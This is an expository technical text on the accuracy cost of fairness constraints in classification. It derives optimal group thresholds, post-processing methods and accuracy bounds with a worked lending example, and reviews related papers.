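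Chamon and Ribeiro used the same kind of test on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Flipping gender changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's predictions, but fewer than 1% of the predictions of a network trained with the constraint. They note that in such simple cases, hiding gender from the network would also make it insensitive to gender.

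Both experiments use a counterfactual constraint, which compares a model's decision about a person with the decision it would make if the person's recorded gender were different. Neither experiment tests group parity. In the running example, approving all high scorers passes the counterfactual test because the rule ignores group, but it approves 60% of A and 30% of B. Approving all of B's high scorers and a random half of A's achieves demographic parity but fails the counterfactual test, because changing a high scorer's recorded group from A to B raises the chance of a loan from 50% to 100%.

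## The most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint

Approving all of B's high scorers and a random half of A's gives an error rate of 0.29. This is the lowest error rate of any rule with equal approval rates when the lender may use group membership. A lender who sees only scores can only use a constant predictor, which has an error rate of 0.47. Both results come from minimising the Lagrangian one applicant at a time.

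### One applicant at a time

For a fixed multiplier λ, the penalised error is

err(f) + λD(f) = E[η(X)] + E[(1 − 2η(X) + λw(X)) f(X)].

The weight w(x) measures how much the approval of an applicant with features x adds to the disparity. The first term is the same for every classifier. In the second, each applicant contributes separately, so the lender can decide each case without looking at the others. The best choice is f(x) = 1 where the bracket is negative and f(x) = 0 where it is positive. In other words, the lender approves an applicant when

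η(x) > ½ + (λ/2)·w(x).

At λ = 0 the cut-off is the ordinary one half. A positive λ raises the cut-off for applicants whose approval would widen the gap in A's favour and lowers it for those whose approval would narrow the gap. If the unconstrained rule favours B, λ is negative. Slater's condition guarantees that a suitable finite λ exists at any positive tolerance.

Zeng and colleagues reach the same rule through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the test with the most detection power for a given false-alarm rate. That test ranks observations by the detection power they add per unit of false-alarm rate. In the same way, the lender ranks applicants by the accuracy they add per unit of disparity.

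### Separate thresholds for each group

If the lender may use the group, the weight under demographic parity is 1/P(A) for everyone in A and −1/P(B) for everyone in B. The rule becomes one score threshold per group:

t_A = ½ + λ/(2P(A)),  t_B = ½ − λ/(2P(B)).

The average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, is always one half, so the smaller group's threshold moves further from one half. If B made up a tenth of the applicants, lowering its threshold by 0.18 would mean raising A's by 0.02.

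In the running example the groups are equal in size, so the thresholds are ½ + λ and ½ − λ. Nothing changes until λ reaches 0.3, where they stand at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. At that point A's high scorers and B's low scorers are borderline, and the lender has two ways to close the gap:

- Rejecting all of A's high scorers would add 0.18 to the error and remove 0.6 of disparity, which is 0.3 per unit.
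- Approving all of B's low scorers would add 0.21 to the error and remove 0.7 of disparity, which is also 0.3 per unit.

The unconstrained disparity is 0.30, so exact parity raises the lowest error by 0.09, to 0.29. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 0.30, the lowest error is 0.29 − 0.3ε. To reach exact parity, the lender can reject 150 of A's high scorers, approve 150 of B's low scorers, or do some of each, for a total of 150 changes. The common approval rate can therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60% with the same number of mistakes, although the choice of rate matters to applicants.

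*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an early proof that group-specific thresholds are optimal. The setting is pretrial detention, where the "yes" decision is to detain, and the objective is to maximise the violent crime prevented minus a fixed cost for each person detained. The argument for demographic parity needs no multipliers, because for any detention rate the two groups share, the best rule detains the riskiest defendants in each group up to that rate.

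The argument for equal false positive rates uses an exchange. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk defendants in a group and releases some high-risk ones. Releasing those low-risk defendants and detaining the same number of high-risk ones lowers the group's false positive rate. The court can then detain more people until the rate returns to its original level. The number of harmless people detained is then the same as before, so the net increase in detentions consists entirely of people who would have committed crimes.

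The theorem covers exact parity and does not give formulas for the thresholds. It assumes that the features reveal the group and that scores have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, so no noticeable share of people has the same score. Under those assumptions, the best rule is deterministic and unique. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also consider a conditional version of demographic parity, such as equal detention rates across groups among defendants with the same number of prior convictions. The threshold then depends on both the group and the number of convictions.

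### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Under equal opportunity, an approval affects the constrained rate only if the applicant would repay, so the weight is proportional to the score. It is η/P(A, Y = 1) in A and −η/P(B, Y = 1) in B. Zeng and colleagues solve for the thresholds:

t_A = 1/(2 − λ/P(A, Y = 1)),  t_B = 1/(2 + λ/P(B, Y = 1)).

The two ways of closing the gap now add different amounts of error. Rejecting a high scorer from A adds 0.6 expected mistakes and lowers the expected number of approved repayers by 0.8, in a group with 280 expected repayers. This adds 0.21 in error per unit of disparity removed. Approving a low scorer from B also adds 0.6 expected mistakes, but raises the expected number of approved repayers by only 0.2, in a group with 190. This adds 0.57 per unit, so the lender changes only its decisions for A.

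Without the constraint, the true positive rates are 0.857 for A and 0.632 for B. To lower A's rate to B's, the lender rejects about 26% of A's high scorers, or 79 people, and the error rises to about 0.247. At λ = 0.21 the formulas give thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.32 for B, so B's low scorers remain below their threshold.

Equalised odds needs one multiplier for true positive rates and another for false positive rates. The lender approves an applicant from A when

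2η − 1 > λ₁·η/P(A, Y = 1) + λ₂·(1 − η)/P(A, Y = 0).

For B, the right side uses B's probabilities and has the opposite sign. Both sides are linear in η, so each group usually still has a single threshold. In the running example, λ₁ = 0.156 and λ₂ = 0.169 put the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2 again. This time only one pair of approval rates for the borderline applicants meets both constraints. The lender approves 79% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and 13% of B's low scorers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.22, and the error is 0.265. Their approval rates still differ by 8 percentage points, which demographic parity would not allow.

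### Why ties need randomisation

As with the attribute-blind lender, the optimal multiplier does not determine how the group-aware lender should treat applicants exactly at the threshold. In the running example under demographic parity, these are all of A's high scorers and all of B's low scorers. Under a deterministic rule based on score and group, A's possible approval rates are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, while B's are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so the only such rules with zero disparity approve everyone or nobody. Without randomisation, the group-aware lender could not get its error below 0.47 at zero disparity.

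In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) add a little random noise to every score before applying the thresholds, so that a threshold can divide applicants whose scores were tied. In the running example, with symmetric noise, the lender approves 77% of A's high scorers and 23% of B's low scorers, which makes both approval rates 46%. The noise can be tiny, and the error it adds is proportional to its size. For lenders who want a deterministic rule, Xian and Zhao suggest accepting approximate fairness.

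Noise does not help when a whole group ties. Suppose the lender knew exactly who in group A would repay, while B's scores stayed at 0.8 and 0.2. The unconstrained error would be 0.10, all of it in B. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates. B's are 0.63 and 0.10, and improving either would cause a larger loss elsewhere. The lender would therefore have to reject 103 applicants from A who it knows would repay and approve 21 who it knows would not, raising the error to about 0.22.

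In that case λ₁ = P(A, Y = 1) and λ₂ = −P(A, Y = 0). These values make the two sides of the approval condition equal for every score in A, so a threshold cannot determine whom to approve in that group. This can happen even with continuous scores, whenever one group's scores are so informative that every pair of rates achievable for the other group lies well inside the set achievable for it. Xian and Zhao list equalised odds among the cases where the optimal rule may have to randomise for this reason. Zeng and colleagues' threshold formula does not cover this case because it excludes these multiplier values.

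Accuracy parity has the same feature in a purer form. Its Lagrangian weights the two groups' error rates by P(A) + λ and P(B) − λ. As long as both weights are positive, the best threshold in each group remains one half and the gap in error rates does not change. The gap closes only when the better-served group's weight falls to zero, so that either decision for any of its members contributes equally to the Lagrangian. If the lowest possible error rates were 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, the lender could reach exact parity by deciding a randomly chosen quarter of A's applications with a coin toss. This would raise the overall error from 0.15 to 0.20 without improving any decision in B.

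### When the lender may not use the group

An attribute-blind lender has to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. Under demographic parity it approves when

η(x) > ½ + (λ/2)·[P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)].

The threshold now varies from person to person. It equals one half for applicants whose features give no information about their group, because P(A | x) then equals P(A), and it moves further from one half as the features become more informative about group. Xian and Zhao describe it as a mixture of the two group thresholds, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group. However, the multiplier generally differs from the group-aware lender's.

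Menon and Williamson derived this rule for approximate fairness, which earlier work had not covered. When the group itself is one of the features, their rule reduces to separate group thresholds. For equal opportunity, their correction multiplies the score instead of adding to the threshold, and it depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to A if they would repay. They do not say how to compute the multiplier λ for a given tolerance. Zeng and colleagues show how to do this for continuous scores and weights. They prove that the disparity never rises as λ increases and that the error never falls as λ moves away from zero, so the optimal λ is the one closest to zero that meets the tolerance.

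In the running example, A makes up two thirds of the high scorers and 36% of the low scorers. The blind lender's only information about an applicant's group is the score, which doesn't identify the group reliably. To reduce the disparity by 0.10, the blind lender must reject a third of all high scorers, 100 from A and 50 from B. This lowers A's approval rate by 20 points and B's by 10, so the drop in B's rate cancels half the effect of the drop in A's. The group-aware lender gets the same reduction by rejecting 50 people from A, and makes 30 additional mistakes compared with the blind lender's 90.

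Exact equal opportunity also requires the blind lender to approve high and low scorers with the same probability. If it approves high scorers with probability h and low scorers with probability l, the gap in true positive rates is 0.226(h − l), which is zero only when h = l.

| Exact constraint | Group-aware error | Attribute-blind error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.247 | 0.47 |
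| Equalised odds | 0.265 | 0.47 |
| Demographic parity | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Barring the use of the group does nothing here to reduce disparity, because the unconstrained rule already ignores the group. It only makes the disparity more expensive to remove. But the difference would be much smaller if the lender had other features that revealed the group. Suppose it also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. Most of A lives in the north and most of B in the south, in the same proportions among high and low scorers, and the address says nothing about repayment beyond the score. The lowest error at exact demographic parity then depends on how many applicants live in their own group's part of the city:

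| Share living in their group's part of the city | Attribute-blind error |
|---|---|
| 50% (address uninformative) | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.339 |
| 90% | 0.301 |
| 100% (address reveals the group) | 0.29 |

At 90%, the blind lender comes within about one percentage point of the group-aware one by using address as a stand-in for group. It applies a threshold of 0.80 to high scorers in the north and rejects 59% of them, including 9 of the 15 who belong to B. In the south, the threshold for high scorers is 0.29 and all of them get loans, including the 30 who belong to A. The ban therefore shifts rejections among high scorers from a random selection of A to people who live where A's members usually live.

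A single threshold still has the advantage, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, of holding everyone to the same standard, which is a common understanding of equality. Group thresholds openly give this up, and so does a blind rule tuned for demographic parity, because it applies different thresholds to applicants with the same score depending on their address. Building the blind rule also requires group labels, so a lender banned from collecting them could not build it directly.

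In the address example, the lender chooses whose decisions to change by comparing the error added per unit of disparity removed. Rejecting high scorers in the north adds 0.335 and approving low scorers in the south adds 0.341, so the lender starts in the north. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) turns this ranking into a general method. The "bias score" of a decision is the change in disparity from reversing it, divided by the accuracy lost. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the optimal rule reverses the unconstrained decision wherever the bias score passes a cut-off.

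Reversals reduce accuracy least for people with scores near one half, about whom the lender is least certain. Chen and colleagues compare this with university admissions, where closing a gender gap typically disadvantages applicants of borderline ability. Equalised odds needs two bias scores and a linear rule that combines them. In one of their simulated examples, tightening the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some decisions that the looser constraint had reversed, so no single ranking of people works at every tolerance. The theorem assumes that the bias scores have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

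### Several groups and several labels

With more than two groups, each group gets its own multiplier. Yang and colleagues give every combination of attributes its own group m and compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate. Under demographic parity, their attribute-blind rule simplifies to approving when

η(x) > ½ + Σ_m λ_m·(P(m | x)/P(m) − 1).

If the constraint limits the ratio of the rates instead of their difference, the smallest permitted ratio δ replaces the 1 in the bracket. The derivation also covers attributes that define overlapping groups, and it is the first to include accuracy parity. The rule assumes that the lender knows the probability of each combination of group and label given the features. It assigns every tied applicant the same arbitrary approval probability. This would not work in the running example under equalised odds, where A's tied high scorers need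 an approval probability of 0.79 and B's tied low scorers need one of 0.13.

With more than two labels, a threshold on one score no longer describes the decision. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) instead uses optimal transport, the theory of moving a distribution of mass from one place to another at the lowest total cost. Each applicant is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the possible labels. Giving the applicant label y moves that point to the corner where label y has probability 1. The cost of the move is 1 − η_y(x), the probability that the label is wrong, so the total cost is the error rate.

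Demographic parity requires every group to send the same share of its members to each corner. The lowest error is therefore the lowest cost of moving all the groups to a common distribution q on the corners:

lowest error = min over q of Σ_a P(a)·½W₁(r_a, q).

Here r_a is the distribution of scores in group a, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance needed to move one distribution onto another, where the distance of each move is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Half that sum is the probability of a mistake. The minimising q is a barycentre, a kind of average of distributions.

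In the running example, suppose the target approval rate is 30% for both groups. In group A, the lender approves 150 high scorers, with 0.2 expected mistakes each. It rejects the other 150 high scorers, with 0.8 expected mistakes each, and the 200 low scorers, with 0.2 each. This gives 190 expected mistakes in group A. Group B adds 100, for a total of 290 per 1,000 applicants, as before.

Xian and colleagues allow any number of groups and labels, a positive tolerance and scores with ties, since a transport plan may split the people at one point between several corners. However, their theorem covers only demographic parity and only lenders who may use group membership in their decisions. It also shows that parity does not reduce accuracy when all groups have the same distribution of scores, because the same decision rule is then best for each group.

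Zhang and colleagues cover many labels without using the group, and include equal opportunity and equalised odds. For demographic parity, their classifier picks the label i with the highest value of

η_i(x) + Σ_a λ_{i,a}·(1 − P(a | x)/P(a)).

The classifier adjusts each label's probability by a bonus or penalty that depends on what can be inferred about the group from the features. The theorem requires only that the constraints be feasible, which constant predictors guarantee, and needs no continuity assumption. When several labels tie for the highest adjusted value, the constraints again determine how to randomise among them.

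### Post-processing

The formulas suggest a simple way to build a fair classifier, called post-processing because it leaves the trained model unchanged. For a group-aware lender under demographic parity, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to estimate η from past loans, without any fairness constraint.
2. Apply the model to a separate sample of applicants and record the distribution of scores in each group.
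3. Increase the multiplier from zero, which moves the two thresholds apart, until the difference in approval rates is within the tolerance.
4. If many applicants share the score at a threshold, choose among them at random.

A lender that changes the tolerance repeats only the last two steps. An attribute-blind lender also trains a second model to predict the group or, for equal opportunity and equalised odds, the group and the label together. If the probabilities used are the true ones and ties are handled correctly, the resulting classifier is the most accurate one that satisfies the fairness constraint.

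When the lender uses estimated scores, the accuracy it loses depends on how far they are from the true scores. Replacing η with an estimate η̂ changes the calculated error of any fixed rule by at most E|η̂ − η|. The lender can misjudge both the rule it chooses and the better rule it passes over, so under demographic parity it loses at most twice that amount. Xian and Zhao prove a bound of this size for general losses. If the estimates are off by 0.02 on average, the lender makes at most 40 additional mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

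Whether the result is still fair depends on the criterion. Suppose the lender's model gives B's low scorers a score of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Under demographic parity, the best way to close the gap now appears to be approving B's low scorers, so the lender approves 150 of them. Parity still holds exactly, because the approval rates depend only on how many people are above each threshold. The error is still 0.29, since approving B's low scorers was already one of the optimal solutions.

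Under equal opportunity, the same mistake leaves the true positive rates unequal and raises the error. The model overestimates how many of B's low scorers are good risks, and therefore how many good risks the lender turns away. To equalise the estimated true positive rates, the lender approves 257 of B's low scorers. The actual rates are then 0.86 in A and 0.90 in B, and the error is 0.354, compared with an optimum of 0.247. If the lender measured the true positive rates on applicants with known outcomes, it would stop after 214 approvals, with equal rates. The error would still be 0.329, because the lender would still be moving the wrong group's threshold.

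Errors in a blind lender's group predictions can also break the constraint. Xian and Zhao show that it is enough for the predictions to be right on average among people who receive the same predictions, even if they are wrong for individuals. Their bound on the lost accuracy grows weaker as the tolerance shrinks. With an error of 0.01 in the group predictions, normalised by group size, the bound is 0.18 at a tolerance of 0.10, but at a tolerance of 0.01 it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

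Post-processing can also fail because the trained model has discarded information that a fair rule needs. Hardt and colleagues proposed correcting a trained predictor to meet their fairness criteria, but *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives an example in which this correction can only produce a constant predictor, even though an accurate fair rule exists.

Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Of those who would repay, 95% belong to group A, and of those who would default, 95% belong to group B. In both groups, 90% of those who would repay have a good credit history, compared with 10% of those who would default. The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, with an error of 0.05. A lender who keeps only these decisions cannot distinguish between applicants in the same group, so to satisfy equalised odds it must approve everyone at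 the same rate, which gives an error of 0.50. But approving only applicants with a good credit history, and all of them, satisfies equalised odds with an error of 0.10.

Keeping the scores solves this problem. In A, applicants with good histories score 0.99 and those with bad histories score 0.68, while in B the scores are 0.32 and 0.01. Thresholds of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B reproduce the rule based on credit history. A model trained with a loss such as squared error estimates these scores, but one trained only to get the decision right need not. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* shows that training with a hinge loss instead of the error rate can lead to the same failure.

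The problem can return when the model class is restricted. If the lender's models may use only one feature, the best unconstrained model uses group membership, with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 for the two groups. No later correction can recover the information in the credit history, which the lender would have chosen as the feature if it had imposed the constraint during training.

How often this matters depends on the models in use. Xian and Zhao cite Cruz and Hardt (2024), who found that post-processing did better than constrained training on real data, which suggests that ordinary trained models often keep enough information. Xian and Zhao also cite a theoretical result from Globus-Harris and colleagues (2023) that post-processing matches training under the constraint if the scores are multicalibrated with respect to the model class. This roughly means that the scores are right on average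 in every part of the population that models in the class can pick out. The one-feature model does not meet this condition, because it gives A's applicants with a bad credit history a score of 0.95, but only 68% of them would repay.

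## Upper and lower bounds on the accuracy cost

The formulas for the most accurate fair classifier require the true scores, which no lender has. Bounds on the accuracy cost require only the error rate and disparity of an existing classifier and the base rate of each group.

### An upper bound from the constant predictor

Take a classifier f whose disparity D is larger than the tolerance ε, and a constant predictor c. For each applicant, the lender applies f with probability ε/D and the constant otherwise. The constant contributes no disparity, so the mixture has disparity (ε/D) × D = ε and meets the constraint. Its error rate is

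(ε/D)·err(f) + (1 − ε/D)·err(c).

If f is the unconstrained optimum, subtracting err(f) gives the bound

accuracy cost at ε ≤ (1 − ε/D) × (err(c) − err(f)).

The bound is tightest when the constant classifier is the more accurate of "always yes" and "always no". It holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity. It also holds for equalised odds if D is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, because mixing shrinks both gaps by the same factor. For accuracy parity, the constant classifier has to be a fair coin flip.

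In the running example, the unconstrained rule has an error rate of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.30, and rejecting everyone has an error rate of 0.47. The table compares the bound with the exact costs of demographic parity.

| Tolerance | Upper bound | Attribute-blind cost | Group-aware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

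The attribute-blind lender cannot improve on the mixture. The group-aware lender has an accuracy loss equal to a third of the bound at every tolerance because, unlike the mixture, it does not have to reject high-scoring applicants from B.

The lender can use the mixture with any trained model, including a neural network, without knowing the true scores. If a model has a disparity of 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.10, applying the model to a random half of the applicants and rejecting the rest halves the disparity and meets the tolerance. This is rarely a good policy, but the accuracy it loses is an upper bound on what a better method would lose.

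The upper bound on the accuracy cost is low when positive labels are rare. If 5% of patients have a disease, a classifier that declares everyone healthy has an error rate of 5%, so none of these three constraints can reduce accuracy by more than five percentage points. But that classifier is useless as a test, so a constraint can cause a large practical loss even when it reduces accuracy only slightly.

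### A lower bound from the base rates

A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes in that group. Wrongful approvals push the approval rate above the base rate and wrongful rejections push it below, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turn this observation into a lower bound. Under exact demographic parity both groups have the same approval rate r, so

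|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − r| + |r − p_B| ≤ err_A + err_B.

The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in base rates, |p_A − p_B|. If the classifier has a disparity of ε instead of zero, the bound becomes |p_A − p_B| − ε.

With base rates of 0.56 and 0.38, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.18 under exact parity, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.09 or more. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is also at least 0.09.

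This bounds the error itself, not the accuracy cost, and in the running example it is far too low to be informative. The scores leave so much uncertainty that the two error rates sum to 0.40 even without a constraint. Under exact parity, the group-aware lender's sum is 0.58.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult census data shows the same pattern. The base rates for earning at least $50,000 were 0.310 among men and 0.113 among women, a difference of 0.197. They trained one network to predict income and a second to infer gender from the first one's internal features, and penalised the first network whenever the second inferred gender correctly. The table compares their measurements with the two bounds. Its last column gives the error rate of mixing the unpenalised network with a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. That rule by itself would be wrong for about 24.6% of people.

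| Penalty weight | Disparity | Lower bound on sum of error rates | Measured sum | Measured overall error | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.162 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.166 | 0.231 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.201 | 0.232 |

At a weight of 5, the penalty removed most of the disparity and raised the error by 0.9 percentage points, whereas the mixture would have raised it by 7.4. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly changed the disparity. Each bound allows too wide a range of outcomes for anyone to have predicted these results from it.

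### Perfect prediction

The lower bound is exact when prediction is perfect. Suppose the lender knows who will repay and must approve the same share r of each group, with r between 0.38 and 0.56. It rejects a fraction 0.56 − r of group A who would repay and approves a fraction r − 0.38 of group B who would default. The two groups' error rates sum to 0.18, and the overall error is 0.09.

The accuracy cost is thus 0.09, the same as for the group-aware lender with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The perfectly informed lender has to reverse 90 decisions, each adding one mistake. The lender with noisy scores has to reverse 150 decisions, each adding 0.6 expected mistakes. The totals are equal because the gap in base rates is 0.6 times the gap in the shares of high scorers.

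Group sizes affect the overall loss of accuracy but not the sum of the two groups' error rates. If B made up a tenth of the applicants, the perfectly informed lender could leave its decisions about A unchanged and approve 56% of B. The error rate would be 0.18 in B but 0.018 overall. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large.

Requiring equalised odds does not reduce the accuracy of a perfect predictor, even when base rates differ between groups, because the criterion only compares people with the same label. Requiring demographic parity does reduce it when base rates differ, because that criterion compares whole groups.

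### Noise in one group only

Almost perfect prediction can be much worse for equalised odds than perfect prediction. In *Beyond Blackwell*, van Rooyen (2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, each with half its members labelled positive. The decision-maker sees one yes-or-no signal but not the group. The signal always matches the true label in the first group and is wrong with probability 2q in the second, where q is between 0 and ½.

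Following the signal gives an error rate of q, which is the lowest possible without a constraint. To find the fair rules, let s₁ be the probability of approval after a positive signal and s₀ the probability after a negative one. Among people with a negative label, the approval rates are

s₀ in the first group,

(1 − 2q)s₀ + 2q·s₁ in the second.

These are equal only if 2q(s₁ − s₀) = 0, which requires s₁ = s₀. The same condition holds for people with a positive label. Therefore only constant predictors satisfy equalised odds, and with equal numbers of positive and negative labels, every constant predictor has an error rate of ½. If q = 0.01, the signal is wrong for 2% of the second group, and requiring exact equalised odds raises the lowest error rate from 1% to 50%.

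If the same amount of noise were spread evenly, so that the signal was wrong with probability q in both groups, following it would satisfy equalised odds without losing accuracy. Demographic parity also loses no accuracy in van Rooyen's example, because half of each group gets a positive signal. The base rates are equal, so the whole accuracy cost comes from the difference in noise.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, and above all on exact parity. Following the signal produces gaps of 2q in the true and false positive rates, so a tolerance of 2q removes the cost completely. At smaller tolerances the best rule is the mixture from the upper bound, and the lowest error rate is

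½ − (ε/2q)(½ − q).

With q = 0.01, this is 0.50 at a tolerance of zero, 0.255 at 0.01 and 0.01 at 0.02. The optimal multiplier is 24.5 for tolerances below 0.02, so the trade-off curve is extremely steep there.

Letting the rule use group membership also removes most of the accuracy cost. The decision-maker can follow the signal in the second group and reverse it 2% of the time in the first. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.02, for an error rate of 2%.

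Van Rooyen uses the example to compare sources of information. David Blackwell's theory ranks one source above another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. The first is then at least as good for every decision. Van Rooyen proves that this still holds under a fairness constraint, so adding noise to the data can never reduce the minimum error of a fair rule. Replacing the data entirely with noise leaves only constant predictors, which also shows why their error is an upper limit on that minimum.

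### How often only constants are fair

The third important assumption is that the signal takes only two values. An attribute-blind lender whose signal can take k values chooses k approval probabilities. Exact demographic parity between two groups imposes one linear equation on these probabilities, and equalised odds imposes two. Constant predictors always satisfy these equations, and some non-constant predictors also do whenever k exceeds the number of equations by at least two.

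When the features take only two values, one fairness equation is enough to rule out every non-constant rule. This happens to the attribute-blind lender in the running example and to the decision-maker in van Rooyen's example. With three values, demographic parity always allows a non-constant rule, but equalised odds usually does not. Real applications have many more combinations of features than equations, so some non-constant rule is fair, although it may be no more accurate than the best constant rule.

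Richer data cannot help with some combinations of criteria. The conflict between independence and separation also applies to features. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, if base rates differ, features that are independent of group both overall and within each true label cannot help to predict the label. Rules based on such features need not be constant, but they predict no better than constant rules.

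### The price of fairness

Operations researchers measure the cost of fairness as a ratio. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, study a central decision-maker who divides scarce resources among several parties, such as airport slots among airlines. The efficient allocation maximises the sum of the parties' utilities. The price of fairness is the share of that sum lost under a fair allocation:

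price of fairness = (efficient total − fair total) / efficient total.

The accuracy cost is a difference between error rates, so it does not depend on where the utility scale starts, but the price of fairness does because it is a ratio. In the running example, exact demographic parity raises the group-aware lender's error rate from 0.20 to 0.29. If utility is the number of correct decisions, it falls from 800 to 710, a price of 11%. If the lender instead gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, utility falls from 270 to 180, a price of 33%. The decisions and the number of mistakes are the same in both calculations. For the attribute-blind lender, who can only reject everyone, the price is 34% on the first scale and 100% on the second.

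Bertsimas and colleagues prove bounds on the price of fairness for two rules. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the parties' utilities, so the percentage changes in utility from switching to any other allocation never add up to more than zero. Neither rule is a parity constraint. The bounds assume that the set of attainable utilities is convex and compact. Without that assumption, the price can be arbitrarily large.

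For two parties with equal maximum utilities, their upper bound on the price of proportional fairness is 8.6%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) reduces it to 6.7% and proves that no smaller upper bound holds for all such problems. The price can be higher if the maximum utilities differ, and it is highest when one party could gain far more than the others. These percentages do not bound the accuracy cost of demographic parity or equalised odds.

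### A guarantee when places are limited

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, apply the ratio to predictions used to ration a fixed number of places, such as specialist appointments. Because the number of places is fixed, minimising errors is the same as maximising true positives, the people who need a place and get one. Each true positive lost adds two errors, since one person gets a place without needing it and another needs a place but doesn't get one.

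Suppose a clinic has 10 appointments for 1,000 patients, 500 in each of two groups, and 10 patients in each group are ill. Good records identify the ill patients in group A exactly. Group B has no useful records, so each of its members has a 2% chance of being ill. The best allocation under each rule is as follows:

| Rule | Appointments for A | Appointments for B | Ill patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
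| No constraint | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |

Equal opportunity requires ill patients to have the same chance of an appointment in both groups. Since the clinic can hardly find ill patients in B, it must give B nearly all the appointments and ignore most of the patients it knows to be ill. If each group had 5,000 members but still only 10 ill patients, and there were 10 appointments in all, the clinic would find 0.04 ill patients on average. This number approaches zero as the groups grow, so the ratio has no fixed limit under equal opportunity.

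For proportional fairness, Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the clinic keeps at least half of the true positives of the unconstrained optimum, minus a term for calibration error. In the example it keeps 51%, so the bound is nearly tight. The theorem covers two groups of equal size, a predictor calibrated within each group, a fixed capacity and a score threshold for each group, with randomisation at the threshold if needed.

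When the groups differ in size, the proof replaces one half with the population share of the group that gets more places in the unconstrained optimum. If that group is a tenth of the population, the theorem guarantees only a tenth of the true positives.

The same guarantee holds for demographic parity when the two groups are the same size, and the proof is simpler. If there are k places, each group gets k/2, and the top k/2 members of a group's ranking include at least half of the true positives among its top k.

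Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a weaker form of equal opportunity. It compares the true positives found in each group with the number the clinic could have found by giving that group every appointment. With m groups, this rule keeps at least 1/m of the optimum. In the example, the clinic could find 10 ill patients in A but 0.2 in B, so the rule again gives each group five appointments.

In their simulations, the same loss can look large as a ratio but small as a difference. With places for 1% of the population and about 23 positives per 1,000, the unconstrained allocation found 1.6 positives per 1,000 people. Proportional fairness found 1.3 and equal opportunity 1.1, losses of roughly 19% and 31%. The error rate rose by only about 0.0006 and 0.001, respectively.

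### What *No-Free-Fairness* proves

The broadest claims come from Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, which concludes from its first theorem that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair." The theorem considers any non-negative cost, such as the error rate, and a group b whose lowest achievable cost m is positive. If r is the other group's cost divided by b's, the overall cost is at least

r·m if r ≤ 1, and r·m·(1 − P(b)) if r > 1.

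At exact parity (r = 1), both groups have the same cost as b, which is at least m, so the overall cost is also at least m.

This bound can be informative for error rates. In the earlier example of accuracy parity, where the lowest possible error rates were 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, the bound is 0.20, which equals the overall error of the best fair rule. In the running example, approving all high scorers is the most accurate rule and satisfies accuracy parity exactly, so the theorem does not imply that every rule is bad or unfair.

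The theorem also does not limit the accuracy of classifiers under the more common constraints. Than lists demographic parity and equalised odds among its applications, using the approval rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate as costs. Always predicting no reduces the first two costs to zero, and always predicting yes reduces the third to zero. The lowest achievable cost is therefore zero, so the theorem's main condition fails. The proof also needs the features to reveal who belongs to group b, since otherwise the rule with the lowest overall cost may not have the lowest cost within b.

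The second theorem concerns learning from n examples when a perfect classifier exists. Its proof divides the population outside b into at least 2n cells and gives each cell a random label. The learner sees examples from at most half the cells and has to guess in the rest, so its expected error outside b is at least ¼, and so is the ratio of the two groups' errors. Than presents this as unavoidable disparity, but the bound allows parity, which is a ratio of 1. For example, a learner that tosses a fair coin for everyone has equal error rates and satisfies the theorem. The proof instead establishes the well-known result that no method learns every possible pattern from limited data.

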